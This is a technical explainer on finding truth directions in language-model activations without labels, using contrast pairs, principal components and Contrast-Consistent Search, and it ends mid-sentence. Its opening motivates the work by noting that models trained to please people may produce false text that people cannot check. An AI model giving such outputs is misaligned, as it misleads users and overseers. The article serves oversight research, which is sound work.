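# How prominent truth is among the principal components of contrast-pair activations

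## Contrast pairs, difference vectors and principal components

A large language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each layer, it computes a vector for every token, called an activation, which is usually a few thousand numbers long. In recent years, several groups have searched activations for a pattern that differs between true and false texts, whatever the texts are about. Some of them search without labels that mark which texts are true. They do so because a model trained to imitate or please people may produce false text, and people cannot supply labels for questions they are unable to check.

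A simple label-free method pairs each question in a set with two opposite answers, subtracts the activation for one answer from the activation for the other, and finds the direction in which the resulting vectors vary most. In some experiments that direction separates true answers from false ones, but in others it captures something irrelevant, depending on how prominent truth is among the things that vary in the vectors.

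### From a question to a difference vector

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method for language models. In one example, the prompt quotes a film review, "I loved this movie," followed by a question about whether its sentiment is positive or negative. Adding each answer to the prompt produces two texts, one ending in "positive" and the other in "negative". These form a contrast pair because they contain the same question but opposite answers, so one is true and the other false. Which one is true depends on the review, and here it is the text ending in "positive". For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", the two endings are "Yes" and "No".

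In the usual notation, $x_i^+$ is the text for question $i$ that ends in the first answer ("positive" or "Yes"), and $x_i^-$ is the text that ends in the second. The plus sign marks the answer word, whether or not that answer is true. The model processes the two texts separately, and Burns and colleagues record the activation $\phi(x)$ of each, by default at the last token in the last layer.

The two texts share the review and the question, so much of what the model computes about them should cancel when one activation is subtracted from the other. Two differences remain. One text ends in "positive" and the other in "negative", in every pair of the dataset; and one text is true while the other is false. Only the second difference is of interest, but the first is large and would dominate the subtraction. Burns and colleagues therefore subtract from each activation the mean of its answer group,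 $\mu^+$ for all texts with the first ending and $\mu^-$ for all texts with the second, before they subtract within pairs:

$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-, \qquad c_i = \tilde\phi(x_i^+) - \tilde\phi(x_i^-).$$

The vector $c_i$ is the difference vector of question $i$.

An invented example shows the effect, using two coordinates, the first tracking the answer word and the second tracking truth. A favourable review might give $(5, 1)$ with "positive" attached and $(-5, -1)$ with "negative". An unfavourable one might give $(5, -1)$ with "positive" and $(-5, 1)$ with "negative". The raw differences are $(10, 2)$ and $(10, -2)$, which are nearly parallel because almost all of their length comes from the answer word. The mean is $(5, 0)$ for the "positive" group and $(-5, 0)$ for the "negative" group. After each group's mean is subtracted,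 the difference vectors are $(0, 2)$ and $(0, -2)$, which point in opposite directions according to which answer was right.

Subtracting a mean removes only the average effect of the answer word. In real activations, "positive" may shift the activation more after some reviews than after others, and that variation remains after the subtraction. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) therefore describes the step as a partial removal.

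### Principal components, rank and variance share

Each question has now become one point in a space of several thousand dimensions. Take any direction in that space, project all the points on it, and the projections have some spread. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction of greatest spread, then the direction of greatest spread among those perpendicular to the first, and so on. The directions it finds are the principal components. With $N$ difference vectors, whose mean is zero after the subtraction above, they are the solutions $v_k$ of

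$$\Sigma v_k = \lambda_k v_k, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i c_i^{\top}, \qquad \lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$$

where each $v_k$ has length one and $\lambda_k$ is the variance along it. (Standard PCA centres its input, so it would remove the constant offset between "positive" and "negative" from raw differences anyway. The separate group means matter more to methods that use the two activations of a pair individually.)

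The rank of a component is its place in this order:

$$\operatorname{rank}(v_k) = k.$$

Rank 1 is the direction of greatest variance. Rank says nothing about margins: the component at rank 1 may tower over the next or barely exceed it. For that one needs the variance share, which is the variance along a direction divided by the total. It is defined for any direction $w$ of length one, whether or not $w$ is a principal component:

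$$s(w) = \frac{w^{\top}\Sigma\, w}{\sum_j \lambda_j}.$$

A direction can explain a small share of the variance and still stand out. If variance were spread evenly across 4,096 dimensions, a common width for models of about eight billion parameters, each direction would explain about 0.02 percent.

None of this involves truth yet. To say where truth ranks, researchers need a reference direction, and they get it from labels. A truth direction is a direction along which the activations of true and false texts separate. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, obtain one by training a linear classifier on activations $h$ of statements that they know to be true or false,

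$$P(\text{true} \mid h) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h - \mu)\big),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean activation and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The fitted vector $w$ is the truth direction. Other fitting procedures give somewhat different vectors, and so do other training texts. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found that a direction fitted to affirmative statements alone ("The city of Bhopal is in India") fails on negated ones. "The" truth direction is always the truth direction of some dataset, at some layer.

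A truth direction need not coincide with any principal component. If it lies at an angle to several of them, it has a share of the variance but no rank of its own. Researchers usually then look for the component closest to it, measured by the cosine of the angle between the two (1 for parallel directions, 0 for perpendicular ones). In one analysis by Bürger and colleagues, the first component was nearly parallel to their general truth direction, with a cosine of 0.98.

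### Which side is true

PCA does not determine the sign of a component, because if $v$ solves the equation above, so does $-v$, with the same variance. A component can therefore sort questions into two groups without showing which group holds the questions whose first answer is right. Burns and colleagues turn the first component into a classifier, here called TPC (for "top principal component"), which projects each difference vector onto it and splits the results at zero, but someone must still label the two sides.

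In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues score both namings against the test labels and keep the better one. This small use of labels means that accuracy cannot fall below 50 percent and that pure guessing scores slightly above it on average. Coin-flip answers to 400 questions, for example, would average about 52 percent. An appendix to the same paper describes a way to name the sides without labels. If two statements land on opposite sides, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement and joining them with "or" makes a true one. Seeing where these compound statements land would show which side is true, provided the model can handle such compounds.

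### Three sets of vectors

Researchers have run PCA, or close relatives of it, on three kinds of vectors, and the percentages they report do not share a denominator.

Burns and colleagues analyse difference vectors, in which subtraction has removed much of what the two texts have in common. Poulis and colleagues analyse the activations of single statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", with no opposite to subtract. Truth is then only one of many differences between statements that contribute to the total variance, along with others such as which city is named.

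Bürger and colleagues take statements on six topics, among them the locations of cities and the symbols of chemical elements, and subtract each topic's mean activation. Then they average the true statements of each topic into one vector and the false statements into another, and run PCA on these averages. Differences between statements within a group mostly cancel in the average, which suits their aim of finding how many dimensions truth occupies once other variation is removed. For affirmative and negated statements together, the first two components account for more than 60 percent of the variance in the averaged vectors. In the same model, the same two directions account for about 10 percent of the variance in the raw activations.

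The first component's share of the variance also depends on the number of vectors. Affirmative statements on six topics yield twelve averages, one for the true statements and one for the false statements in each topic. If a topic has as many true statements as false ones, its two averages are exact opposites after centring. Twelve such vectors span at most six dimensions, so the first component must hold at least a sixth of the variance, even if truth were represented entirely differently in every topic. There is no such guarantee with hundreds of difference vectors. The same representation of truth may therefore give a share of 60 percent with averaged activations and 10 percent with single statements, and no fixed rule converts one figure into the other.

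### From gender pairs to "salient" truth

Researchers ran PCA on differences between matched items before they used this method to study truth. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word. Theirs had 300 dimensions and came from a corpus of news articles. They took ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender (such as she and he, daughter and son, Mary and John) and ran PCA on the ten difference vectors. A single component explained most of the variance. With only ten vectors, the first component would explain a sizable share even by chance, so they repeated the analysis on sets of ten random vectors. Averaged over 1,000 draws, the shares declined much more gradually from one component to the next. They concluded that the first component probably captures gender,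 and used it to measure and reduce stereotyped associations in the embedding.

Burns and colleagues describe TPC as similar in spirit to the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, except that TPC needs no labels. Bolukbasi and colleagues knew which word of each pair was the female one, so they could write every difference in the same order. Nobody knows in advance which text of a contrast pair is true, so the order follows the answer word, and the truth component of the difference vector points one way for some questions and the opposite way for others. PCA can detect truth because of this variation, since subtracting the mean would remove a component that pointed the same way in every pair.

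In a companion essay, *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits*, one of the paper's authors gives reasons to expect a language model to represent truth as a direction. A run of true statements makes further true statements more likely, so representing truth should help a model predict text, and neural networks often represent useful features as directions. The paper makes the stronger claim that "representations of truth tend to be salient in models", because a truth-like direction can often be found with little data, sometimes a single contrast pair, and can often be found by taking the first principal component of the difference vectors. That component's average accuracy is close to that of the paper's main method, and Burns and colleagues infer that truth often lies in a direction of high variance. The accuracy shows that the first component separates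 true from false better than chance, but it doesn't show how much of the variance that component holds, or whether truth is spread over several components of which the first captures only a part.

The main method is Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which trains a probe $p(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot \tilde\phi(x) + b)$ without labels to give each text of a contrast pair a probability of being true. Training minimises $\big(p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big)^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2$ averaged over all pairs. The first term pushes the two probabilities to sum to one, and the second pushes the smaller one towards zero. The prediction for a question is the average of $p(x_i^+)$ and $1 - p(x_i^-)$. As with a principal component, someone must still specify which side means true.

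Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy these conditions perfectly, at least for a probe flexible enough to express it. The CCS objective alone therefore does not single out truth, although the hope behind CCS was that few other features would satisfy the conditions. In their experiments, the search returned whichever property was most prominent in the activations. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film-review prompts, PCA on the difference vectors sorted the reviews by that word, and its accuracy on sentiment fell to chance. The activations still represented sentiment, but less prominently than the added word.

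TPC depends on rank by construction because it uses only the first component. If truth is at rank 2, TPC misses it, even if the second component cleanly separates true from false. CCS depends on rank less strictly, since its objective does not include variance, but Farquhar and colleagues found that its predictions largely resemble those of PCA. A high rank also does not establish what the direction represents. The companion essay raises the possibility that current models represent only what a human would say is true, and on questions that people answer correctly, labels cannot be used to distinguish that feature from truth.

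## What sets a feature's rank and its share of the variance

Truth is the top principal component of the difference vectors only if it varies more across them than any other feature that remains after the subtraction. A little algebra shows which features remain and why a modest change to a dataset can move truth from rank 1 to rank 2.

### What survives the subtraction

Let $\phi(q, s)$ be the activation for question $q$ with answer $s$, where $s$ is $+1$ for the first answer and $-1$ for the second. Any two vectors have a midpoint and a half-difference, so it is always possible to write

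$$\phi(q, s) = A(q) + s\,B(q).$$

Here $A(q)$ is the average of the two activations and contains whatever the question contributes regardless of the answer. $B(q)$ is half their difference, which is the effect of the answer on this particular question. With bars for averages over all questions, the group means are $\bar A + \bar B$ and $\bar A - \bar B$. Subtracting them, and then subtracting within the pair, gives

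$$c(q) = 2\big(B(q) - \bar B\big).$$

$A(q)$ cancels, however large it is, and so does the average effect of the answer. The remainder is how the answer's effect varies from question to question, which statisticians call an interaction.

Truth is an interaction of this kind. Let $y(q)$ be $+1$ if the first answer is right and $-1$ if the second is. A text is true when $s\,y(q) = +1$, so its truth depends on the answer and the question together. In logic, this combination is an exclusive or (XOR). A commenter on the LessWrong post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* suggests that models may treat truth as a basic feature "even though it is fundamentally an XOR in the contrast pair approach".

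Any other property of the question competes with truth if it changes how the answer affects the activation. In the "Banana" experiment of Farquhar and colleagues, for example, the inserted word appears in both texts of a pair, so its own contribution belongs to $A(q)$ and cancels. PCA still sorted the reviews by that word, which is possible only if the word changed the effect of the answer.

Such a combination seems to have no use, so a model might not represent it. The LessWrong post tested this on Llama-2-13B, an open-weight model from Meta, with statements about the locations of cities and their negations. Half of the statements began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". The post's author subtracted the means of negated and unnegated statements separately, as in a contrast-pair experiment, and a linear classifier could still identify the combination of name and negation. When the author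 shuffled the model's weights, the classifier no longer beat 75 percent accuracy, which is achievable without any representation of the combination, so the result depends on the learned weights.

The effect may not be general. A commenter who combined the names with the sentiment of product reviews, in a different model, also got no higher than 75 percent. In Llama-2-13B, the combination was much less prominent than its parts. Negation appeared in the first principal component and the name in the third, but their combination appeared only from about the sixth onwards. Commenters suggested that features that help to predict text may get more of the model's capacity, and that useless combinations arise by accident, for instance because two features share attention heads (the parts of the network that move information between tokens) and so alter each other slightly. On this account, truth would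 be prominent if it helps the model predict text, and most rival features would be weak, though not necessarily all.

### A truth feature and one rival

Suppose that each difference vector contains truth, one rival and noise:

$$c_i = y_i\,a\,t + h_i\,b\,u + \varepsilon_i.$$

The vectors $t$ and $u$ are perpendicular and have length one. The rival property $h_i$ and $y_i$ are each $+1$ for half of the questions and $-1$ for the other half, and the two are independent. There are 1,000 dimensions, each with noise of variance 0.1, and $a = 3$.

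If $b = 4$, the variance is $16.1$ along the rival direction $u$ and $9.1$ along the truth direction $t$, out of a total of $9 + 16 + 100 = 125$. Truth therefore has rank 2 and about 7 percent of the variance. Along $t$, the two groups lie at $+3$ and $-3$ with a standard deviation of about 0.32, so projecting on $t$ classifies almost every question correctly. TPC projects on $u$ instead, so its accuracy is at chance.

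If $b = 2$, truth moves to rank 1 and TPC becomes almost perfect, but truth's share rises to only about 8 percent. The table adds three variations on these cases, assuming enough data for PCA to find the true components.

| Setting | Truth's variance share | Truth's rank | Accuracy of the truth direction | Accuracy of TPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b = 4$ | 7.3% | 2 | almost 100% | 50% |
| $b = 2$ | 8.1% | 1 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
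| $b = 2$, noise variance 0.5 in every dimension | 1.9% | 1 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| $b = 4$, noise variance 9 along $t$ only | 13.4% | 1 | 84% | 84% |
| $b = 2$, first answer right for 90% of questions | 3.1% | 2 | almost 100% | 50% |

More noise in every dimension cuts truth's share of the variance to a quarter but doesn't change its rank. More noise along $t$ alone makes the truth direction a worse classifier, yet TPC improves from 50 to 84 percent. PCA counts all variance along a direction, including the spread within the true group and within the false group, so the extra noise raises truth's rank above the rival's.

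In practice, rivals are rarely independent of truth. Suppose $b = 4$ and $h_i$ agrees with $y_i$ on three quarters of the questions. The first component then tilts about 30 degrees from $u$ towards $t$, but the sign of each projection still follows $h_i$. TPC scores 75 percent, entirely because $h_i$ matches $y_i$ that often.

The last row of the table shows the effect of label balance. If a fraction $p$ of the questions have the first answer ("yes", say) as the right one, the variance of $y_i$ is

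$$1 - (2p - 1)^2 = 4p(1-p),$$

and truth's variance shrinks by this factor. The reason is that most texts ending in "yes" are then true, so the mean of their group contains part of the truth feature, and subtracting the mean removes it. At $p = 0.7$ the factor is 0.84, which is harmless here. At $p = 0.9$ it is 0.36, and truth's contribution falls from 9 to 3.24, below the rival's 4. The ranks swap at $p \approx 0.87$. Burns and colleagues avoid this by balancing the labels of every dataset, and the effect of imbalance in real activations is a matter for experiments on datasets. The same factor applies to the rival, so a word that an experimenter inserts into half of the prompts has the largest variance it can have.

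Imbalance also makes splitting at zero less accurate. With $p = 0.9$, centring moves the two groups along $t$ from $+3$ and $-3$ to $+0.6$ and $-5.4$. Even if PCA found $t$ exactly, about 3 percent of the "yes" questions would land on the wrong side of zero.

### Components with nearly equal variance

If $a = b = 3$, truth and the rival have the same variance, and so does every direction in the plane that $t$ and $u$ span. The first component then depends on chance variation in the sample. In 600 pairs, $y_i$ and $h_i$ will agree slightly more or slightly less than half the time, and this imbalance usually pulls the first component close to one of the diagonals, $(t + u)/\sqrt{2}$ or $(t - u)/\sqrt{2}$. Along $(t + u)/\sqrt{2}$, questions with $y_i = h_i$ project far from zero on the correct side. The other half project near zero, where noise and small tilts of the component determine the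 side. TPC's accuracy therefore averages 75 percent over repeated samples, although the model represents truth cleanly and no other direction has more variance.

A version of the Davis–Kahan theorem, a standard result on how eigenvectors respond to errors in a matrix, describes this instability. Let $\Theta$ be the largest angle between the space of the first $k$ true components and the space of the first $k$ components that PCA estimates from a sample. In the form that *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) gives,

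$$\sin\Theta \le \frac{2\,\lVert \hat\Sigma - \Sigma \rVert}{\lambda_k - \lambda_{k+1}},$$

where $\hat\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the sample and the numerator contains its largest error along any direction. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, derived a bound of this type that needs only the gap between the true variances, which makes it easier to apply than the original theorem.

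With $a = 3$ and $b = 4$, the gap between the first and second variances is 7. With $b = 3.1$ it is 0.61, so for the same sampling error the bound on the first component is more than eleven times looser. The gap between the second variance and the noise is 9 in both cases. When the first two variances are close, the plane containing truth and the rival is therefore much more stable than either component within it. Truth can then rank first in one sample and second in the next without any change in the model, so it is more informative to examine the leading components together.

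### How many pairs PCA needs

Noise alone can hide a direction if there are too few pairs. Take $N$ difference vectors in $D$ dimensions with equal noise in every direction and a single extra feature. Let $\ell$ be the variance along the feature's direction, noise included, in units of the noise variance. As $N$ and $D$ grow in a fixed ratio, the largest variance in the sample stands out from the noise only if

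$$\ell > 1 + \sqrt{D/N}.$$

Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, proved this for complex-valued Gaussian data with at least as many samples as dimensions, and conjectured that the threshold is the same for real data. Contrast-pair activations are real-valued and usually have more dimensions than there are pairs. Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, cover that case without assuming Gaussian data.

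Burns and colleagues sample 1,000 examples from most datasets and use 60 percent of them for training, which gives 600 pairs per prompt. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, $D/N$ is about 6.8 and the threshold is $\ell \approx 3.6$. To reach it, the feature must add about 2.6 times the variance that the noise has in one direction. At the threshold, the feature's direction has about 0.09 percent of the total variance, including the noise.

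*Sparse PCA* (2024) explains that when a feature is below the threshold, the first sample component becomes perpendicular to it in the limit, so PCA fails completely. With 600 pairs, PCA would give no useful estimate of a truth direction just under the threshold. That direction would still classify about 95 percent of questions correctly if it were known, because its two groups lie 1.6 standard deviations on either side of zero.

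Recovery above the threshold is gradual. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives the limit for the squared cosine between the estimated component $\hat v$ and the true direction $v$:

$$(\hat v^{\top} v)^2 \to \frac{1 - \gamma/(\ell-1)^2}{1 + \gamma/(\ell-1)}, \qquad \gamma = D/N.$$

With 600 pairs in 4,096 dimensions, if a feature has twice the variance needed for detection, the cosine between the estimated component and the true direction is only 0.57. The estimated component would classify about 90 percent of new questions correctly, compared with 99 percent for the true direction. With ten times the variance needed, the cosine is 0.89. In the worked example above, truth's variance is 90 times that of the noise, so 600 pairs would easily be enough.

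The number of pairs also affects the variance share. PCA picks the direction in which the sample happens to vary most, and this inflates the leading variances. In pure noise, the largest sample variance is about $(1 + \sqrt{D/N})^2$ times the true noise variance, a factor of 13 for 600 pairs in 4,096 dimensions. The first component would then hold about 0.3 percent of the total variance with no feature present, compared with 0.02 percent if the sample varied equally in every direction, as the noise does. Baik and Silverstein found the same inflation for genuine features in simulations. In one, with 1,000 Gaussian samples in 2,000 dimensions, a direction with a true variance of 4 had a sample variance of 6.4, close to the predicted 6.7.

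These formulas assume very large samples and noise that is equal in all directions. According to *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (2009), when the numbers of pairs and dimensions are fixed, the chance of losing the direction rises with the noise, without a sharp threshold. Activations also vary much more in some directions than in others, so the figures give a sense of scale but should not be used as a test for any particular model.

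Wu, Sun and Yang (2025), in *PCA++*, examine how uneven variation affects paired data. In their model, the two members of a pair share a signal but have independent backgrounds. Multiplying the members together and averaging over pairs cancels the background in expectation, but with limited data a strong background direction can still displace the signal from the first component. For one signal of variance $\lambda_A$ and one background direction of variance $\lambda_B$, in units of the noise, they show that the squared cosine between the first component and the signal cannot exceed $2\lambda_A/\sqrt{\lambda_B D/N}$ in the limit. With $N = 600$ pairs, $D = 4{,}096$ dimensions and $\lambda_A = 9$, the bound drops to one half when $\lambda_B$ reaches about 190. Contrast pairs are less favourable because a rival interaction reverses with the answer, as truth does, and so does not cancel even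 in expectation. It dominates the first component as soon as its variance exceeds that of truth.

### The order within a pair

Some researchers who have labels subtract the false text from the true one instead of following the answer words. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, does this with pairs such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." He proves that the order makes no difference to the directions he extracts, because reversing a pair turns $c_i$ into $-c_i$ and

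$$(-c_i)(-c_i)^{\top} = c_i c_i^{\top}.$$

The sum of these products is the same whichever order is chosen within each pair, so scrambling the labels within pairs does not change the directions computed from it.

This holds only if nobody subtracts a mean from the differences afterwards. Applied to the worked example, the true-minus-false order multiplies each difference vector by $y_i$:

$$y_i c_i = a\,t + y_i h_i\,b\,u + y_i\varepsilon_i.$$

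The truth term is now the constant $a\,t$, so standard PCA removes it when centring the data, which leaves only noise along $t$. The rival feature still varies, so it has rank 1 even if $b$ is much smaller than $a$. Vicidomini avoids this by decomposing the differences without centring them.

The contrasting words in his pairs change from pair to pair, so he can't subtract a common answer effect. He therefore ends each sentence with a full stop and records the activation there, because both sentences share that token. When he left out the full stop, the axis separated true from false slightly better than chance even in the embeddings, before the network had computed anything. Averaged over six models, a true sentence scored above a false one 53.4 percent of the time.

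Vicidomini also mixed affirmative pairs with negated ones in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model. The leading direction of the differences then had a cosine of 0.96 with the direction that distinguishes affirmative from negated truth, and only 0.16 with the general truth direction. The worked example predicts this. The truth direction for negated statements was partly opposite to the one for affirmative statements, with a cosine of $-0.415$ at a neighbouring layer. If the two truth vectors are equally long, the part that reverses under negation has $(1 + 0.415)/(1 - 0.415) \approx 2.4$ times the variance of the part they share. The reversing part is then a rival with $b^2 \approx 2.4\,a^2$, so it is the first component.

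### Variance rewards confidence and consistency

A decomposition due to Nora Belrose, an interpretability researcher, helps to explain why TPC and CCS often agree. Choose a direction, and let $X$ and $Y$ be the projections on it of the normalized activations for the first and second answers. Both have mean zero, so

$$\operatorname{Var}(X - Y) = \underbrace{E[X^2] + E[Y^2]}_{\text{confidence}} \; \underbrace{-\, 2E[XY]}_{\text{consistency}}.$$

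The first two terms are large when the texts score far from zero, as they would if the scores represented confident true-or-false judgements. The last term is large when the two texts of a pair score on opposite sides of zero, as a statement and its negation should. If a direction gives both texts of each pair the same score, the terms cancel and the variance is zero. The CCS loss likewise penalises probabilities that are close to 0.5 or that don't sum to one, so PCA already favours much of what CCS was designed to find.

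CCS and principal component analysis differ in how much the length of a difference vector matters. A CCS probability cannot exceed one, so once a pair is classified confidently, a longer difference vector has almost no further effect. Variance has no upper limit, and a difference vector twice as long contributes four times as much, so a few long vectors could in principle determine the first component. Vicidomini checked for this in four models by rescaling every difference to the same length. The resulting axes had cosines of 0.97 to 0.98 with the originals, so long vectors had little influence on the axes in his data.

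Neither term refers to truth. In the noiseless worked example, the projections on the truth direction are $X = a\,y_i/2$ and $Y = -a\,y_i/2$, and the three terms add up to $a^2$. The projections on the rival direction are $X = b\,h_i/2$ and $Y = -b\,h_i/2$, which are just as consistent, and the three terms add up to $b^2$.

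## How often the first component separates true from false

TPC succeeds on some datasets and fails on others, so no single example shows how reliable it is. Burns and colleagues tested it on all 60 combinations of six models and ten datasets, alongside methods that don't depend on a component's rank. They reported accuracies, which are only indirect evidence of where truth ranks among the components.

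### Six models, ten datasets

RoBERTa and DeBERTa read a whole text at once and learn by filling in hidden words, while GPT-J predicts the next token. T5, UnifiedQA and T0 each combine an encoder that reads the input with a decoder that writes the output. All six had appeared by 2021. Burns and colleagues also trained RoBERTa and DeBERTa to judge whether one sentence implies another, so that these two models could answer questions directly.

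Two of the datasets involve identifying the sentiment of a review, and two the topic of a text. Two more concern the relation between texts, such as whether one implies the other. The remaining four cover yes-or-no questions about a passage, causes and effects of events, endings of short stories, and physical common sense. A true answer is therefore usually one that fits a text in the prompt, and less often a fact the model has memorised.

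Each dataset has about nine prompts, and each prompt usually gives 600 training pairs (300 for the smaller cause-and-effect set). The remaining 40 percent of the examples form the test set. The default setting pools a dataset's prompts, so each combination of model and dataset has one first component, usually computed from about 5,400 difference vectors. For the encoder-decoder models, Burns and colleagues used activations from whichever half generally gave CCS the lower training loss, which was the encoder for T5 and UnifiedQA and the decoder for T0.

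The table compares TPC with four other methods. Calibrated zero-shot picks the answer to which the model assigns the higher probability, after shifting the threshold so that both answers come up equally often. BSS looks, without labels, for a direction along which the difference vectors form two tight groups. The supervised probe is a logistic regression trained on both normalized activations of each pair, with the correct labels.

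| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | TPC | BSS | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 64.6 / 65.7% | 62.6 / 63.6% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 76.5 / 77.0% | 76.8 / 77.9% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 59.9 / 60.8% | 60.7 / 61.9% | 78.0% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 66.7 / 68.3% | 69.7 / 67.4% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 78.3 / 78.8% | 79.3 / 80.0% | 89.8% |
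| Mean of these five | 67.2% | 71.2% | 69.2 / 70.1% | 69.8 / 70.2% | 83.7% |
| T0 | 90.5% | 77.6% | 58.9 / 65.3% | 76.7 / 79.0% | 90.7% |

Where a cell has two figures, the first comes from the paper's main text and the second from its appendix. According to the paper, both tables average over all prompts and datasets in the same setting. PCA has no random starting point, so the discrepancy must come from a difference in data, preprocessing or code, presumably between separate runs. The two figures differ by less than one point for the five-model mean but by more than six points for TPC on T0. The means exclude T0 because its developers trained it on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test examples.

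### What the averages allow

TPC's accuracy is 19 to 20 points above the 50 percent expected by chance, and the supervised probe's is about 34 points above. TPC's margin is therefore 57 to 60 percent of the probe's on average, but the proportion varies widely between models.

A model's average accuracy also limits how many datasets TPC can have done well on. Accuracy can't fall below 50 percent on any dataset, because TPC's two groups are labeled true and false in whichever way scores higher. If TPC reached 90 percent on $n$ of a model's ten datasets, and the datasets count equally, the model's average would be at least $50 + 4n$ percent. GPT-J's average of about 60 percent therefore allows at most two such datasets.

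| Model | TPC's margin as a share of the supervised probe's | Most datasets, out of ten, on which TPC could reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 49–53% | 3 |
| DeBERTa | 73–75% | 6 |
| GPT-J | 35–38% | 2 |
| T5 | 48–53% | 4 |
| UnifiedQA | 71–72% | 7 |
| T0 | 22–38% | 2 or 3 |

The average scores imply that, without T0, TPC reached 90 percent in at most 22 of 50 combinations and the supervised probe in at most 40. The true count for TPC may be much lower than 22, because middling scores on every dataset would produce the same averages as a mixture of successes and failures.

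The supervised probe's accuracy is a generous upper bound, however, because the probe receives both activations of a pair, including the part $A(q)$ that the two texts share and that cancels from the difference vector. Whether a film review is favourable is a property of the review, so a model could represent it in $A(q)$ without representing whether the attached answer is true. The supervised probe could predict the right answer from that information, which is absent from the difference vectors. Some of the gap between TPC and the supervised probe may therefore be unrelated to where truth ranks among the principal components.

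BSS avoids this problem because it works on the same difference vectors as TPC. On most models the two methods score within a couple of points of each other, but on T0 BSS is 14 to 18 points more accurate. T0's difference vectors therefore often contain a direction that separates true from false better than the first component does. This is the clearest sign in the table that truth is not always the first component. T0 answers about 90 percent of the questions correctly, so a lack of ability does not explain the first component's lower accuracy.

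T0's results also depend heavily on the prompt. In the main text, the standard deviation of TPC's accuracy across prompts, averaged over datasets, is 13.0 points on T0 and averages 4.7 on the other models. In the appendix, the figures are 6.8 and 4.1. Two leading components of nearly equal variance could produce this instability, but Burns and colleagues' table gives no variances, so it can't confirm this explanation.

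TPC recovers the smallest shares of the supervised margin on GPT-J and T0, the only two models whose activations come from a decoder. A decoder's last layer is used directly to predict the next token, so at the end of a text its activation may mostly represent what comes next rather than whether the text so far is true. Six models are too few to establish this pattern, especially since they also differ in size and training. The choice of layer probably matters too, since Burns and colleagues found that CCS did better in the middle layers of T5 and UnifiedQA than in the last one.

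### From accuracy to rank

Suppose that the projections on the first component form two equally common groups, one for each right answer, and that each group has a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. If the groups are centred at $+m$ and $-m$, splitting at zero classifies a fraction $\Phi(m)$ correctly, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The variance along the component is $1 + m^2$, and the difference between the groups contributes $m^2$ of it. The proportion of the component's variance that the right answer explains is therefore

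$$\frac{m^2}{1+m^2}, \qquad m = \Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}).$$

At 95 percent accuracy this proportion is 73 percent, so the component mostly reflects truth, or something that closely matches it. The proportion falls to one half at 84 percent accuracy, 22 percent at 70 percent accuracy (about TPC's average), and 6 percent at 60 percent accuracy. A first component with 60 percent accuracy therefore mainly reflects something else, even if its accuracy is well above chance.

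These proportions are shares of the variance along one component, not of the total variance of the difference vectors. The formula applies to a single component, but the 70 percent figure is an average over many, some of which may be nearly perfect and others useless.

Low accuracy is harder to interpret than high accuracy. If TPC scores 50 percent, truth may be at rank 2 or rank 50, or the model may not represent it at all. A score of 75 percent can result from a tie with a rival feature or from a rival that partly matches the right answer, as in the worked examples. Researchers can distinguish these cases by testing later components against the labels or by measuring the angle between each component and a truth direction, but Burns and colleagues' table reports accuracy only for the first component.

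### How close TPC comes to CCS

Farquhar and colleagues cite an earlier analysis according to which TPC and BSS are roughly 97 to 98 percent as effective as CCS. These figures follow from the means in the main text of Burns and colleagues' paper ($69.2/71.2$ is 97 percent and $69.8/71.2$ is 98 percent). With the means in the appendix, both ratios would be about 98.5 percent. The argument is that CCS's effectiveness comes mostly from the contrast pairs and that its loss adds little, since standard methods find nearly as good a direction from the same pairs.

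Ratios of raw accuracies exaggerate the similarity, because a coin flip would also be 70 percent as accurate as CCS. Comparing margins over chance gives lower figures:

| Method | Share of CCS's accuracy | Share of CCS's margin over 50% |
|---|---|---|
| TPC, main text | 97% | 91% |
| BSS, main text | 98% | 93% |
| TPC, appendix | 98% | 95% |
| BSS, appendix | 99% | 95% |

The argument still holds after this correction. CCS also has a small advantage unrelated to its loss, since it fits an offset $b$ while TPC always splits at zero. But all three methods do much worse than the supervised probe, and CCS recovers only 63 percent of the supervised margin, so TPC's closeness to CCS does not mean that the first component usually captures truth well.

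Similar averages could also conceal different predictions, so Farquhar and colleagues compared CCS and PCA question by question. They used T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. If two methods with accuracies $p$ and $q$ made their errors independently, they would agree on a fraction

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

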